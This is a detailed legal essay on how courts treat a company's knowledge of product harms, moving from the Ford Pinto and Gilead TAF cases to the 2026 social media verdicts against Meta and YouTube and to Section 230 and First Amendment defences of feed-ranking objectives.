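Ford wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The styling required the fuel tank to be behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), Justice Tamura described how prototypes leaked fuel in Ford's crash tests at 21 miles per hour, and how the results reached the executives who approved production. A stronger rear structure, a smooth axle housing, a better bumper and eight more inches of space would have cost a total of $15.30 per car. With those changes, the tank would have survived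 being hit at 34 to 38 miles per hour by a car the size of the one that hit Gray's. That car was travelling at 28 to 37 miles per hour.

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that sum. It ruled that "malice", which California required for punitive damages, included conscious disregard for the safety of others. A jury could therefore punish Ford for knowingly leaving the danger in place when it could have fixed it cheaply, even though nobody at the company wanted to hurt anyone.

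Tamura was summarising the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs, as appeals courts do after a verdict. Harley Copp, a former head of crash testing whose employment Ford had ended, was the main witness on what managers knew. But his successor confirmed that the test results went up the chain of command, and a report discussed at a 1971 meeting covered the savings from delaying even minimal fixes.

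The memo most people associate with the Pinto case is poor evidence of why Ford designed the car as it did. It compared the cost of preventing fires with a dollar value for each death, and is often taken as proof that Ford decided it was cheaper to let Pinto drivers die. But Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, showed in a 1991 article that the memo was about American cars in general and not the Pinto, according to a summary on the legal blog Overlawyered. Ford had prepared it for federal regulators, who put a dollar value on lives in their own analyses. The case against Ford doesn't depend on the memo, because the crash tests and the cost of each fix are also evidence.

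Internal documents at social media companies can mislead in the same way. Meta's estimate that hiding like counts would reduce advertising revenue by 1% doesn't prove that it traded children's health for money, since jurors are also supposed to weigh the cost of a safer design. The Pinto evidence was damaging because the danger was death by fire and the fix cost less than 1% of the car's target price. Meta's fix was also cheap in percentage terms, but the evidence that it would prevent serious injury was much weaker.

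### The safer drug that Gilead held back

A company's duty to its customers is harder to define when its product, unlike Ford's car, isn't defective but the company has a safer one in the laboratory. Gilead Sciences sold TDF, an HIV medicine that could damage patients' kidneys and bones. In 2001 or soon after, it tested a related drug, TAF, on 20 people for 14 days and compared them with 10 people taking TDF. According to the patients who later sued, this confirmed that TAF worked just as well with less risk. Gilead stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010, and got approval to sell it in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired.

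The patients alleged that Gilead had held back TAF so that it could profit first from TDF and then from TAF. Gilead replied that the trial hadn't shown a meaningful improvement, and that a clearly better drug would have brought in an extra $1 billion. Lower courts had allowed about 24,000 patients to pursue negligence claims, Stempel reported for Reuters in May 2026. The patients conceded that TDF wasn't defective, but argued that Gilead had been careless in holding TAF back.

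On 3 August 2026 the California Supreme Court rejected the claims. Justice Groban, writing for the majority in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), held that a drug maker owes users of a non-defective drug no duty of care when deciding whether and when to market an allegedly safer one. Gilead couldn't know from a two-week trial on 30 people that TAF, the alternative drug, was safer, because drugs that look promising early on often fail in larger trials. Even if TAF had passed those trials, regulators would have had to approve it and doctors to choose it. Groban also worried that companies might stop testing backup drugs if plaintiffs could use early results against them.

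Justice Evans dissented. The patients had alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer, and she thought the majority had decided a question of fact that belonged to a jury. This seems a fair criticism, although the majority answered that it had to consider drug makers as a group, not Gilead's particular motives. Chief Justice Guerrero agreed with the result but would have gone further and held that no manufacturer is liable in negligence for injuries from a product without a defect. The majority also had "significant doubts" about such claims but left the question open for other industries.

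Meta's shelved test of hidden like counts differs from the Gilead case, despite the resemblance. Someone suing Meta over it wouldn't concede that Instagram was free of defects. She would argue that the visible counts were the defect and that hiding them was the safer design, and Groban made clear that ordinary design claims survive. Much of his reasoning also depends on how slowly drugs reach patients. Gilead expected to spend about $100 million on further trials and approval, while Meta had already tested the change on real users and needed nobody's permission to launch it.

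The decision could still help social media companies. They could cite it to argue that a small early study, such as the pilot for Project Mercury, doesn't amount to knowledge, though plaintiffs could reply that Meta chose not to finish that study. And if a jury decides that a feed isn't defective, a plaintiff in California will struggle to win merely by showing that the company had tested a better one.

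### Is a feed a product?

Product liability law developed around physical objects, and the Third Restatement defines a product as tangible property, plus things like electricity that people buy and use in a similar way. Courts have been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom guide liable after readers picked and ate poisonous mushrooms, but it suggested that faulty software might be different.

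A feed is partly like the guide and partly like a machine. In 2023 the two judges in charge of the main social media cases took different approaches. Judge Kuhl in Los Angeles rejected the product liability claims but let the ordinary negligence claims proceed, so the jury in the first trial there decided whether the companies had been negligent. Judge Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland asked whether each feature of the apps was more like a physical product or the expression of ideas. She let product liability claims proceed over several features, such as inadequate parental controls.

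The answer will soon be simpler in Europe. A 2024 EU directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It doesn't cover information, such as the content of an e-book, so lawyers may still argue about whether a harmful feed is faulty software or harmful content.

In California, a company that successfully argues its feed isn't a product may end up worse off. The requirement to prove a defect, which protected Gilead, comes from product liability law. Outside that law, the plaintiff can rely on the general duty to take reasonable care, and the company would have to persuade a court to make an exception to that duty, on grounds such as foreseeability and cost.

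### What would the warning say?

A general warning is the easiest to write, but Panelli pointed out that overly broad warnings can be practically useless. In 2024 the US Surgeon General called for a label stating that social media is associated with significant mental health harms for adolescents. Such a label might persuade some parents to delay buying a phone, but a teenager who already has an account would learn very little from it about her own risk.

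The risk to a user depends on what the system has learned about her. To honestly warn the worst-affected tenth of teenagers in Instagram's Explore research, the company would have to tell them that more than half of the posts it recommends to them are likely to make them feel worse about their looks. To do that, it would need a program that recognises such posts and tracks who is getting them. It could use the same program to recommend fewer of those posts. So the better a company can warn users about a personalised feed, the harder it is to justify warning them instead of redesigning the feed.

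### Would anyone have listened?

The plaintiff must also prove that a warning would have made a difference. Courts in many states presume that she would have followed an adequate warning unless the company shows otherwise. Federal judges applying California law have generally refused to presume this, so plaintiffs in those cases need evidence that they would have followed the warning.

A plaintiff's own testimony that she would have heeded a warning isn't very reliable, because anyone who has been badly hurt will sincerely believe it. In a 2024 case about a medical device, the California Supreme Court asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have done. As Groban notes, the court refused to let the outcome depend on what the particular patient says she would have done, because of hindsight bias. The prudent-person test is awkward to apply to a 12-year-old who can't stop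 scrolling, so a court might reasonably ask about her parents instead, if a warning would have reached them.

The companies' own data support both sides on whether a warning would have worked. Fewer than 1% of Instagram's users turned on its optional quiet mode or its reminder to take a break, so a defence lawyer can argue that they would have ignored a warning too. But TikTok's staff found that the belief that the app was addictive put users off more than anything else. This suggests that a blunt warning about addiction would have worked, and it also gave TikTok a commercial reason not to issue one.

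If a company argues that teenagers would have ignored a warning, it can't easily claim that a warning would have been an adequate substitute for a safer design.

### Proving that another objective was safer

In many states, a plaintiff who brings a design claim has to prove that a feed with a different objective or an added constraint was a reasonable alternative. California's strict liability law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, as Guerrero explains in her opinion in the Gilead case. Jurors consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost.

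It is often easy to prove that a redesign was feasible. Facebook, for example, changed the weight its formula gave the angry reaction. A company that constantly runs A/B tests will struggle to argue that it couldn't have tried another formula, and its records may show what it would have lost by switching.

It is harder to prove that an alternative design would be safer. A two-week test can show that users see fewer diet videos, but it can rarely show that fewer of them develop an eating disorder. The alternative might also cause harm. For example, penalizing posts that a model predicts will cause bad experiences could hide posts from people describing their recovery, if the model can't distinguish them from posts that encourage the illness.

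Then the plaintiff has to connect the design to her own injury. Her lawyers could ask the company to rerun its old rankings with a different penalty weight, to see which posts it would have shown her. This would work reasonably well for a single day. Over a year, a different feed would have changed what she clicked on, and those clicks would have changed later rankings, so the reconstruction would become increasingly speculative.

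Statistics help less than one might expect. If a feature multiplies the risk of an illness by *R*, the share of cases among its users that wouldn't have happened without it is roughly

(*R* − 1) / *R*

Suppose that 6% of teenagers become depressed in a year with a feed ranked by time alone, and 5% would with a safer one. The relative risk, *R*, is then 1.2, and about 17% of the depressed teenagers are ill because of the ranking. A civil plaintiff must show that her claim is more likely true than not, so some courts in drug and toxic chemical cases have looked for evidence that the risk at least doubled. At 17%, she would need more evidence about herself, such as what the feed showed her, when her symptoms began, and what else was going on in her life. A state suing over a million teenagers could use the same figures to argue that the ranking caused about 10,000 extra cases, without identifying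 the teenagers affected.

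## What did the 2026 social media trials decide?

Three lawsuits against Meta reached verdicts in 2026. A Los Angeles jury decided one about a young woman's injuries, and New Mexico won the other two. Most of the other cases that came close to a verdict settled, so these three provide most of the evidence of how courts treat a social media company's knowledge.

### Seven questions about each company

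The Los Angeles plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M., was 20 when the verdict came. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and said their designs had hooked her and damaged her mental health. Jurors could hold the companies liable only for harm from features or activities that were part of a platform's "design or operation", according to AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*. The disputed features included Instagram's endless scrolling and YouTube's autoplay.

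The jurors answered yes to all seven questions on Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta and to the same seven questions on the court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube.

| Question | Knowledge it covers | Both companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the company negligent in designing or operating the platform? | None mentioned | Yes |
| 2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? | None mentioned | Yes |
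| 3. Did the company know, or should it reasonably have known, that the design or operation was dangerous, or likely to be, for a minor using it in a foreseeable way? | Actual or constructive | Yes |
| 4. Did it know, or should it reasonably have known, that users wouldn't realise the danger? | Actual or constructive | Yes |
| 5. Did it fail to warn adequately? | None mentioned | Yes |
| 6. Would a reasonable platform company have warned users or told them how to use the platform safely? | None mentioned | Yes |
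| 7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? | None mentioned | Yes |

The verdict forms don't record how the jurors voted, but Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that they split 10–2 on negligence, foreseeability and harm, and 9–3 on damages and how to divide them. California requires nine of twelve votes in a civil case, so the 9–3 votes just met the minimum.

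A juror would answer yes to question 3 whether they thought Meta's executives understood the danger or had carelessly failed to look, so the verdict doesn't show which the jury believed. None of the seven questions requires actual knowledge, although the law firm Hollingsworth LLP wrote that the jury found each company had "knowingly" designed a dangerous product, and the Daily Journal described the jurors' task in similar terms. Judge Kuhl had rejected the product liability claims in 2023, so Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* is wrong that the jury found the companies liable under those theories. Its description of the trial evidence as a picture of constructive knowledge is more accurate.

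### Malice, oppression or fraud

The jury came closest to finding actual knowledge on a third *Verdict Form*, which dealt with damages. The jurors found that K.G.M. had proved by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the one for negligence, that each company acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud".

In California, malice includes conscious disregard for other people's safety, as in the Pinto case, and a company can't consciously disregard a danger that nobody there has noticed. Oppression and fraud also require some awareness, but not necessarily of a danger. Fraud, for example, can mean hiding a fact that the company knows. Because the jurors gave one answer for all three, the verdict doesn't show which they found. The Lanier Law Firm's *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict*, written by the plaintiff's trial lawyers, overstates the verdict by saying that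 the jurors found "malice, oppression, and fraud".

The verdict form has no space for a name either. Under California's rule on punitive damages, the finding should depend on what someone senior did, but the verdict doesn't identify that person or any report they had read.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google's YouTube. It then awarded another $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google. In total, Meta owes $4.2 million and Google owes $1.8 million.

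Kuhl had told the jurors that Meta's stockholders' equity was about $217 billion. The punitive award against Meta is about a hundred-thousandth of that, like a $2 fine for someone with $200,000 in savings. Two jurors told reporters that the panel reached the $6 million total by estimating what an average person might earn and considering what K.G.M. had been through and what work she could now do. This method suits compensation better than punishment, so the amount is a poor guide to how much blame the jurors thought the companies deserved.

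### What the jurors heard

K.G.M.'s lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, argued that the companies knew children's developing minds were vulnerable and targeted them anyway. He relied partly on documents about the companies' engagement goals, including YouTube's aim of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Such a document is good evidence of a company's objective, but little evidence that the company knew its product harmed children. To show that knowledge, a plaintiff needs something like Meta's surveys of teenagers.

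Zuckerberg testified on 18 February that Meta doesn't design its platforms to maximise time spent, and he disputed internal documents that suggested it does. Only two of the twelve jurors spoke to reporters. They said his testimony "didn't sit well with us" and that he seemed to change parts of it. Their comments suggest that a company can't rely on its chief executive to explain away what its staff wrote.

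The companies mainly disputed causation. They pointed to K.G.M.'s early childhood, including her father's departure when she was 3 and alleged verbal and physical abuse by her mother. They also cited her medical records to argue that social media had come up only a little in her treatment and that nobody had diagnosed her with an addiction. Google's lawyer added that YouTube had long offered parental controls, notification limits and quiet hours.

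This defence would have been much stronger if the jury had been asked to find the main cause of her illness. In California a substantial factor only has to be more than remote or trivial, so jurors could accept everything the companies said about her family and still answer yes. K.G.M. also testified that she felt worse away from social media, so she felt compelled to keep scrolling even when it upset her, which, if true, means the feature that kept her watching also hurt her.

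### Why the judge let the verdict stand

On 9 June Kuhl denied the companies' motions to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) quotes her conclusion that substantial evidence connected K.G.M.'s harm to Instagram's design features, regardless of the content she saw there. Kuhl also rejected the companies' defences under Section 230 and the First Amendment.

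The most important passage on knowledge concerns punitive damages. Kuhl found substantial evidence that Meta had run Instagram with "a willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of minors, as quoted in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). She described the evidence against Google in weaker terms, saying it suggested that YouTube put profits ahead of concerns about minors' safety. The center's lawyers represent K.G.M. and chose which sentences to quote, but MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026), a neutral summary, also reports that she found ample evidence for both the verdict and the punitive damages.

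A judge ruling on motions like these asks whether the evidence can support the jury's answers, and she can uphold a verdict even if she might have voted differently. Kuhl's ruling means a reasonable jury could find conscious disregard on this evidence. Another jury could decide from the same evidence that Meta had only been careless, or had done nothing wrong.

Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). The verdict and Kuhl's ruling do not bind any other court, but a published appellate decision would bind trial judges throughout California, so the appeal matters far more to the remaining plaintiffs than the $6 million does.

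### New Mexico's 75,000 violations

New Mexico's child safety case against Meta had two phases. In the first, from 2 February to 24 March, a jury heard the state's claim that Meta had broken the Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, by failing to describe the risks of its platforms accurately.

According to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, the jurors were instructed to count violations by deciding how many people under 18 in the state had used a platform because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. The jurors settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million.

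The 75,000 is therefore an estimate of how many young people Meta misinformed in a way that affected their choice, not a count of lies or injuries. For comparison, an average of about 180,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month between 2018 and 2024, and many more must have used it at some point in those years.

This way of counting also makes the verdict less informative about Meta's knowledge. The jury had to estimate how many teenagers would have stayed away, and that total doesn't depend on how many Meta executives knew about a given risk.

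### The factory

In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard evidence in May without a jury. He had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. The usual remedy is abatement, meaning that whoever created the nuisance must end it.

Meta compared itself to a polluting factory to argue for limits on what the judge could order. If a factory's smoke is making a town ill, Meta argued, a court can order the owner to stop the emissions and repair the existing damage. But the court shouldn't, it said, demolish the factory, obstruct production, or make the owner pay far into the future for illnesses the smoke didn't cause.

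Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation as the pollution. This helped him answer Meta's objection that each user's relationship with an app is private. He found that the harm from the platforms reached schools, hospitals and the police, just as a factory's smoke reaches its neighbors.

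The factory analogy helps in deciding who should pay, but it fits a feed less well in deciding how to fix the problem. A factory can often filter its smoke and keep making the same product. The choice of posts is a large part of what a feed is, and the state argued that this choice was causing harm. Biedscheid ordered several changes to teenagers' accounts but none to Meta's algorithms.

### What the judge said Meta knew

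New Mexico's nuisance statute applies to someone who "knowingly" creates or maintains a nuisance. The older common-law version has no such requirement. Biedscheid found that Meta had created both kinds of nuisance, so his decision includes a finding about knowledge that the Los Angeles jury did not have to make.

He relied on testimony that Meta knew about addiction and problematic use on its platforms. Witnesses also described an internal report showing that Meta knew as early as 2018 that features such as autoplay and endless scroll were "addictive-like". A company presentation from May 2020 drew on nearly 80 of Meta's own studies and described teenagers as very vulnerable to novelty and reward.

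The judge wrote that Meta knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. This could mean only that Meta knew it was maximising engagement, or that it also knew of the harm. The evidence he cited supports the second reading, at least for compulsive use, but it is weaker for eating disorders and suicide.

Like the Los Angeles jury, Biedscheid did not identify any individual who knew of the harm. He attributed the research to Meta without discussing whether its employees' knowledge could be imputed to the company. He probably did not need to, because employees did the research as part of their jobs.

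He came closer than anyone else to treating the objective itself as the wrong. He concluded that the platforms are a nuisance because their purpose and effect is to optimise engagement, even where this damages teenagers' health and safety. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on algorithms, had testified that Meta had alternatives, such as giving more weight to safety, asking users more often what they valued, or measuring value over longer periods than in its usual short experiments.

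### Did the platforms cause the crisis?

The most precise causal estimates came from Zachary Ward, an expert in decision science and health science. He used the state's 2023 survey of students, adjusted for other influences the survey measured, and reviewed the medical literature. He estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media. That was 21% of the children who had any mental health concern. The equivalent share was 26% for symptoms of depression and 40% for disordered eating among middle school students.

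If nearly all teenagers use social media, the 26% implies a relative risk of about 1.35. This is well short of the doubled risk that some courts look for when one person sues, but New Mexico wasn't suing over any particular teenager.

Meta's experts testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. One of them, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's calculations, but Biedscheid found McCrary's own presentation of the data incomplete. Biedscheid thought the other three experts were too restrictive, and preferred witnesses who considered all the evidence together. He also remarked that none of the three regularly treats patients, but this has little bearing on whether a survey can separate cause from correlation.

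Meta's criticism deserves more weight than he gave it. Ward could adjust only for factors the survey covered, and unhappy teenagers may use social media more because they are unhappy. His estimates are also hard to reconcile with the small average effects that Allcott and colleagues measured when people left Facebook or Instagram. But those were short experiments before an election, and they can't show what years of use do to a 13-year-old.

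Another difficulty is that Ward measured the effect of social media in general. A 2024 Pew survey found that 73% of US teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Biedscheid answered that a company can be liable for a nuisance even if others also contributed to it. He also relied on school staff, who said that Instagram caused them the most trouble. Their accounts are decent evidence about fights and bullying at school, but weaker evidence about depression, which a teacher may not see.

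The decision depends only partly on Ward. Biedscheid wrote that, even without the percentages, Meta's methods of increasing engagement would very probably make teenagers more anxious and depressed and cause them to lose sleep. An appeals court could therefore doubt the 21% and still uphold the nuisance finding.

### The abatement fund

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the jury's $375 million. Of the $567 million, $420 million is for treatment, $90 million is for screening, and most of the rest is for prevention and referring children to care. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan, but Biedscheid allowed five years because a longer plan would have paid for harms that don't exist yet. He also reduced the amount to reflect Meta's share of the market and refused to pay for new hospitals or clinics.

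The judge found no earlier New Mexico case of a court setting up such a fund, so he relied on decisions from elsewhere, including one in which California courts made paint companies pay in advance for removing lead paint. Meta's appeal may well focus on the lack of New Mexico precedent and on whether harm to individual app users can be a public nuisance at all. Meta has said it will also appeal the jury's verdict.

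### Promises that employees had warned about

New Mexico's other case against Meta is about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. It has little to do with harm to children, but it produced the clearest findings about who made which statements. In September a jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

The jurors counted about 43.9 million violations. At the maximum penalty, Meta would have owed nearly $219.5 billion, but on 21 October Judge Francis Mathew reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the 26 statements spanned more than 11 years and that many came from Zuckerberg and Sandberg. Mathew found that Facebook continued to make its promises after its own employees warned that it couldn't keep them. For example, it promised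 to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified them about only two apps out of thousands.

These findings go further than those in the child safety cases because they name speakers and dates, and describe warnings from inside the company. They don't establish which warnings each speaker had seen. Meta argued that the state never showed that anyone in New Mexico had seen the statements, relied on them or suffered harm, and that such a large penalty would be unconstitutional. The state's attorney general says Meta has signalled that it will appeal.

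### The cases that settled

The companies avoided a verdict in at least five other cases or groups of cases between May and November.

| 2026 | Case | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| May | Breathitt County schools against four companies | Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled, then Meta a week later; terms undisclosed |
| July | A Florida teenager against four companies | TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled; the plaintiff dropped her case against Meta |
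| August | States against Meta | Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion |
| September | Alabama against TikTok | TikTok agreed to pay at least $100 million |
| October–November | Two teenagers against four companies | All four settled; terms confidential |

The Breathitt County case would have been the first school district trial in Oakland, with Zuckerberg and Mosseri among the witnesses. Lawyers for the schools said 1,200 other districts still had cases pending, according to Claims Journal.

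The states' case got further. It opened on 18 August (Quintana, 2026, *Opening statements in Meta social media addiction trial in Oakland*), and Meta settled before the end of the month. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial*, says the agreement covered 52 attorneys general, many more than the 29 states in the case.

That settlement left unresolved the states' claim that Meta had deceived the public. Deciding it would have required comparing Meta's statements with what the company knew when it made them. In her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers noted that neither side had yet identified the actual statements. She declined to rule on them and told the states to list them before trial, but Meta settled before she could decide.

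The two teenagers in the autumn case were Kadence, 18, from Mississippi, and Shawna, 16, from Illinois. One Los Angeles jury was going to hear both claims. TikTok and YouTube settled weeks before the trial, Meta at the end of October, and Snap on 2 November, just before opening statements. A supporter of the plaintiffs told Bansal that Snap was afraid of what its internal documents would reveal. That may be true, but a settlement isn't an admission that the company knew anything, and a company can also settle because a trial is expensive and juries are unpredictable.

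Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks the companies are settling even cases they might win. He thinks they have decent arguments on causation, but that those arguments are hard to explain to a jury that dislikes the companies. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University compares bellwether trials to statistical sampling, which stops working when the parties can withdraw from the sample. Each of the two main groups contains more than 3,000 cases, but K.G.M.'s is the only case from either group that a jury has decided so far.

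## Do free speech law and Section 230 protect the choice of objective?

The Los Angeles jury and the New Mexico judge could hold Meta liable only because courts had rejected two defences, Section 230 and the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, including by making a company pay damages for it. If either defence covers a company's choice of objective, the company may avoid liability no matter how much it knew about the harm.

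### Where Section 230 came from

Two New York cases led Congress to pass Section 230. In 1991 a federal judge ruled for CompuServe, an early online service sued for defamation over a newsletter it carried. CompuServe had little editorial control over the newsletter, and nobody had shown that it had reason to know what was in it. In 1995 a state judge held a rival service, Prodigy, responsible for a user's defamatory comments, reasoning that Prodigy acted as a publisher because it removed some offensive messages. Together, the rulings made it safer for a service not to moderate at all. Section 230, passed in 1996, says that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

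Under the CompuServe decision, services could still be liable for posts they knew about. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) explains that federal courts saw a danger in that too, because a service that became liable on receiving a complaint would tend to delete whatever people complained about. So when the harm comes from what a post says, Section 230 makes the company's knowledge largely irrelevant, even if the company has studied post A for a year.

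Many courts decide whether a claim treats a company as a publisher by asking what duty the company allegedly broke. If the company could meet that duty only by monitoring or removing what users post, Section 230 bars the claim. A company can meet a duty to build a safer camera without monitoring or removing posts, so Section 230 doesn't bar a claim based on that duty.

### A speed filter and a list of features

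The camera example is close to *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Snapchat had a filter that recorded the user's speed, and the app gave rewards without explaining how to earn them. Parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash argued that these features encouraged young people to drive dangerously fast. The court let their lawsuit proceed because Snap could have designed a safer product without altering anything its users posted.

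*Lemmon* was a fairly easy case because the filter was dangerous even if nobody posted the resulting picture, whereas a ranking formula has no effect without posts to rank.

In November 2023 Judge Gonzalez Rogers applied the same kind of test in Oakland, one feature at a time. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and age checks, which the companies could fix without changing what they published. She ruled out design claims over endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive engagement, because choosing which posts to show, and how many, is a publisher's work. Plaintiffs in the largest group of cases therefore can't directly challenge the objective, but under her rulings a company could still be liable for not disclosing a known risk, even if Section 230 protected the feature that caused it.

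### When the recommendation is the company's own speech

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit limited Section 230 on a different ground. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who accidentally hanged herself. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity. Section 230 covers only information provided by someone else, so it didn't protect TikTok from certain claims.

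This reasoning applies directly to ranking, but it helps plaintiffs less than it seems to, because if choosing a video is TikTok's own speech, TikTok can argue that the First Amendment protects the choice.

Other appeals courts have applied Section 230 to recommendations. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that it protected Facebook against claims that its algorithms had brought posts by the terrorist group Hamas to interested users. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim that Facebook had directed racist content to receptive users to increase its profits. To show that the algorithm was dangerous, the plaintiff had to show that it favoured one type of content over another. Someone suing over post A would have to do the same, and so would face the same problem.

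### Harm from the posts or from the scrolling

On 10 April 2026 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court unanimously allowed the state's case against Meta to continue. The state was suing over four groups of Instagram features:

- about forty types of notification, switched on by default
- endless scroll and autoplay
- stories that disappear after 24 hours and live videos that users can watch only as they happen
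- unpredictable rewards, including a delay that Meta allegedly added between a swipe and the next post

Meta argued that these were decisions about how to publish other people's posts. The court agreed that the features were publishing tools but held that this wasn't enough for immunity. Under the older law of defamation, which the court used to interpret Section 230, a publisher's liability depends both on spreading information and on what the information says. Massachusetts alleged that the features caused compulsive use whatever the posts said, so Section 230 didn't apply. The court found Gonzalez Rogers's orders unpersuasive, partly because she didn't appear to have examined the statute's history.

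At this stage the court had to accept the state's allegations as true, but at trial the state will have to prove that the features themselves cause the harm. A judge has since scheduled a trial without a jury for May 2027, according to Law360's *Meta Set For 2027 Trial In Mass. Social Media Addiction Case*.

The state's four groups don't include the ranking objective, but the court said that using algorithms to publish isn't enough for Section 230 to bar a claim. A plaintiff could probably sue in Massachusetts if she claims that ranking by predicted time left her unable to stop scrolling, but probably not if she claims that it sent her diet videos that made her ill, because that harm depends on what the videos show.

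Meta's research on late-night use fits a design claim well because it concerns when and how long teenagers use the app. But its research on Explore identified posts that made some teenagers feel worse about their looks, so a lawsuit based on it would be partly about those posts. The more precisely researchers identify the harmful content, the more easily the company can argue that Section 230 protects it, but a precise finding also gives the company its best chance of fixing the problem.

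The judge in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court spent only four paragraphs on the Section 230 defence. He asked whether the duty came from Meta's role as a publisher, found no binding decision on similar facts, and followed *Lemmon*, *Anderson* and a 2025 Nevada ruling against TikTok. He concluded that the state was suing over the effects of design, not third-party content. That reasoning is more convincing for lost sleep than for sexual exploitation, which happens largely through messages that users send each other. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred claims against a dating app whose features had matched adults with children. An appeals court in New Mexico doesn't have to follow that decision, but Meta will presumably cite it.

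### Is a ranking formula speech?

The main First Amendment decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The Court said that a platform expresses itself when it removes, labels or demotes posts under its own content standards, much as a newspaper does when it decides what to print. But in a footnote it declined to address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether a platform expresses anything if its algorithm just shows each user whatever it predicts they will like.

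Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered that question in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued on 5 August. A California law, SB 976, bars companies from knowingly giving minors feeds based on their personal data or past behaviour unless a parent consents. By default, it also limits minors to an hour a day of such feeds. Meta, TikTok and Google asked Davila to block these rules while they challenged them. They argued that their feeds carry a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting, and that people made expressive decisions in building them, including the decision to maximise engagement.

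Davila refused, finding that the companies hadn't shown that setting an engagement objective was expressive. He reasoned that the people who set it leave the question of what is interesting to a prediction based on the user's own behaviour. The system can show a teenager a series of cat videos without anyone at the company having judged that cats are good. He called the feed a mirror that reflects users' perceived interests back to them. A rule against hate speech is different because people at the company have judged that hate speech is bad.

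This is the most direct ruling so far on whether the First Amendment protects the choice of objective, and it goes against the companies. But it is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could change the result.

The ruling's weakest part is probably the line it draws between moderation and personalisation. Davila thought the two could be separated, partly because platforms remove forbidden posts before they rank the rest. But ranking formulas can include penalties for things like clickbait, so part of a post's score reflects the company's views about content, even if most of it doesn't. The ruling also means a company that ranks posts only by how long it predicts users will spend on them has less constitutional protection than one that demotes posts it considers harmful.

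Laws that restrict access to a whole platform may be harder to defend. DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge blocked a Virginia law that would have limited minors' daily time on social media. Such a limit affects everything a teenager might read or post there, while under California's rules she can still search for any video she wants.

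The companies claim First Amendment protection for the feed as their own message, while arguing under Section 230 that the harm comes from other people's posts. These arguments can be consistent, since a newspaper expresses itself by choosing which readers' letters to print, even though it didn't write them. Plaintiffs have a similar difficulty because the more convincingly they show that ranking is the company's own act, as in *Anderson*, the more it may look like the company's speech. The Massachusetts approach largely avoids this problem, at least under Section 230, because it depends on how the harm happens and not on whose speech the feed is.

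### Why a warning claim is easier

A company can warn users without removing a post or changing its ranking. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't bar a woman's claim that a website had failed to warn users about a rape scheme. The company knew about the scheme from sources other than its site, and her claim didn't require it to edit or remove anything.

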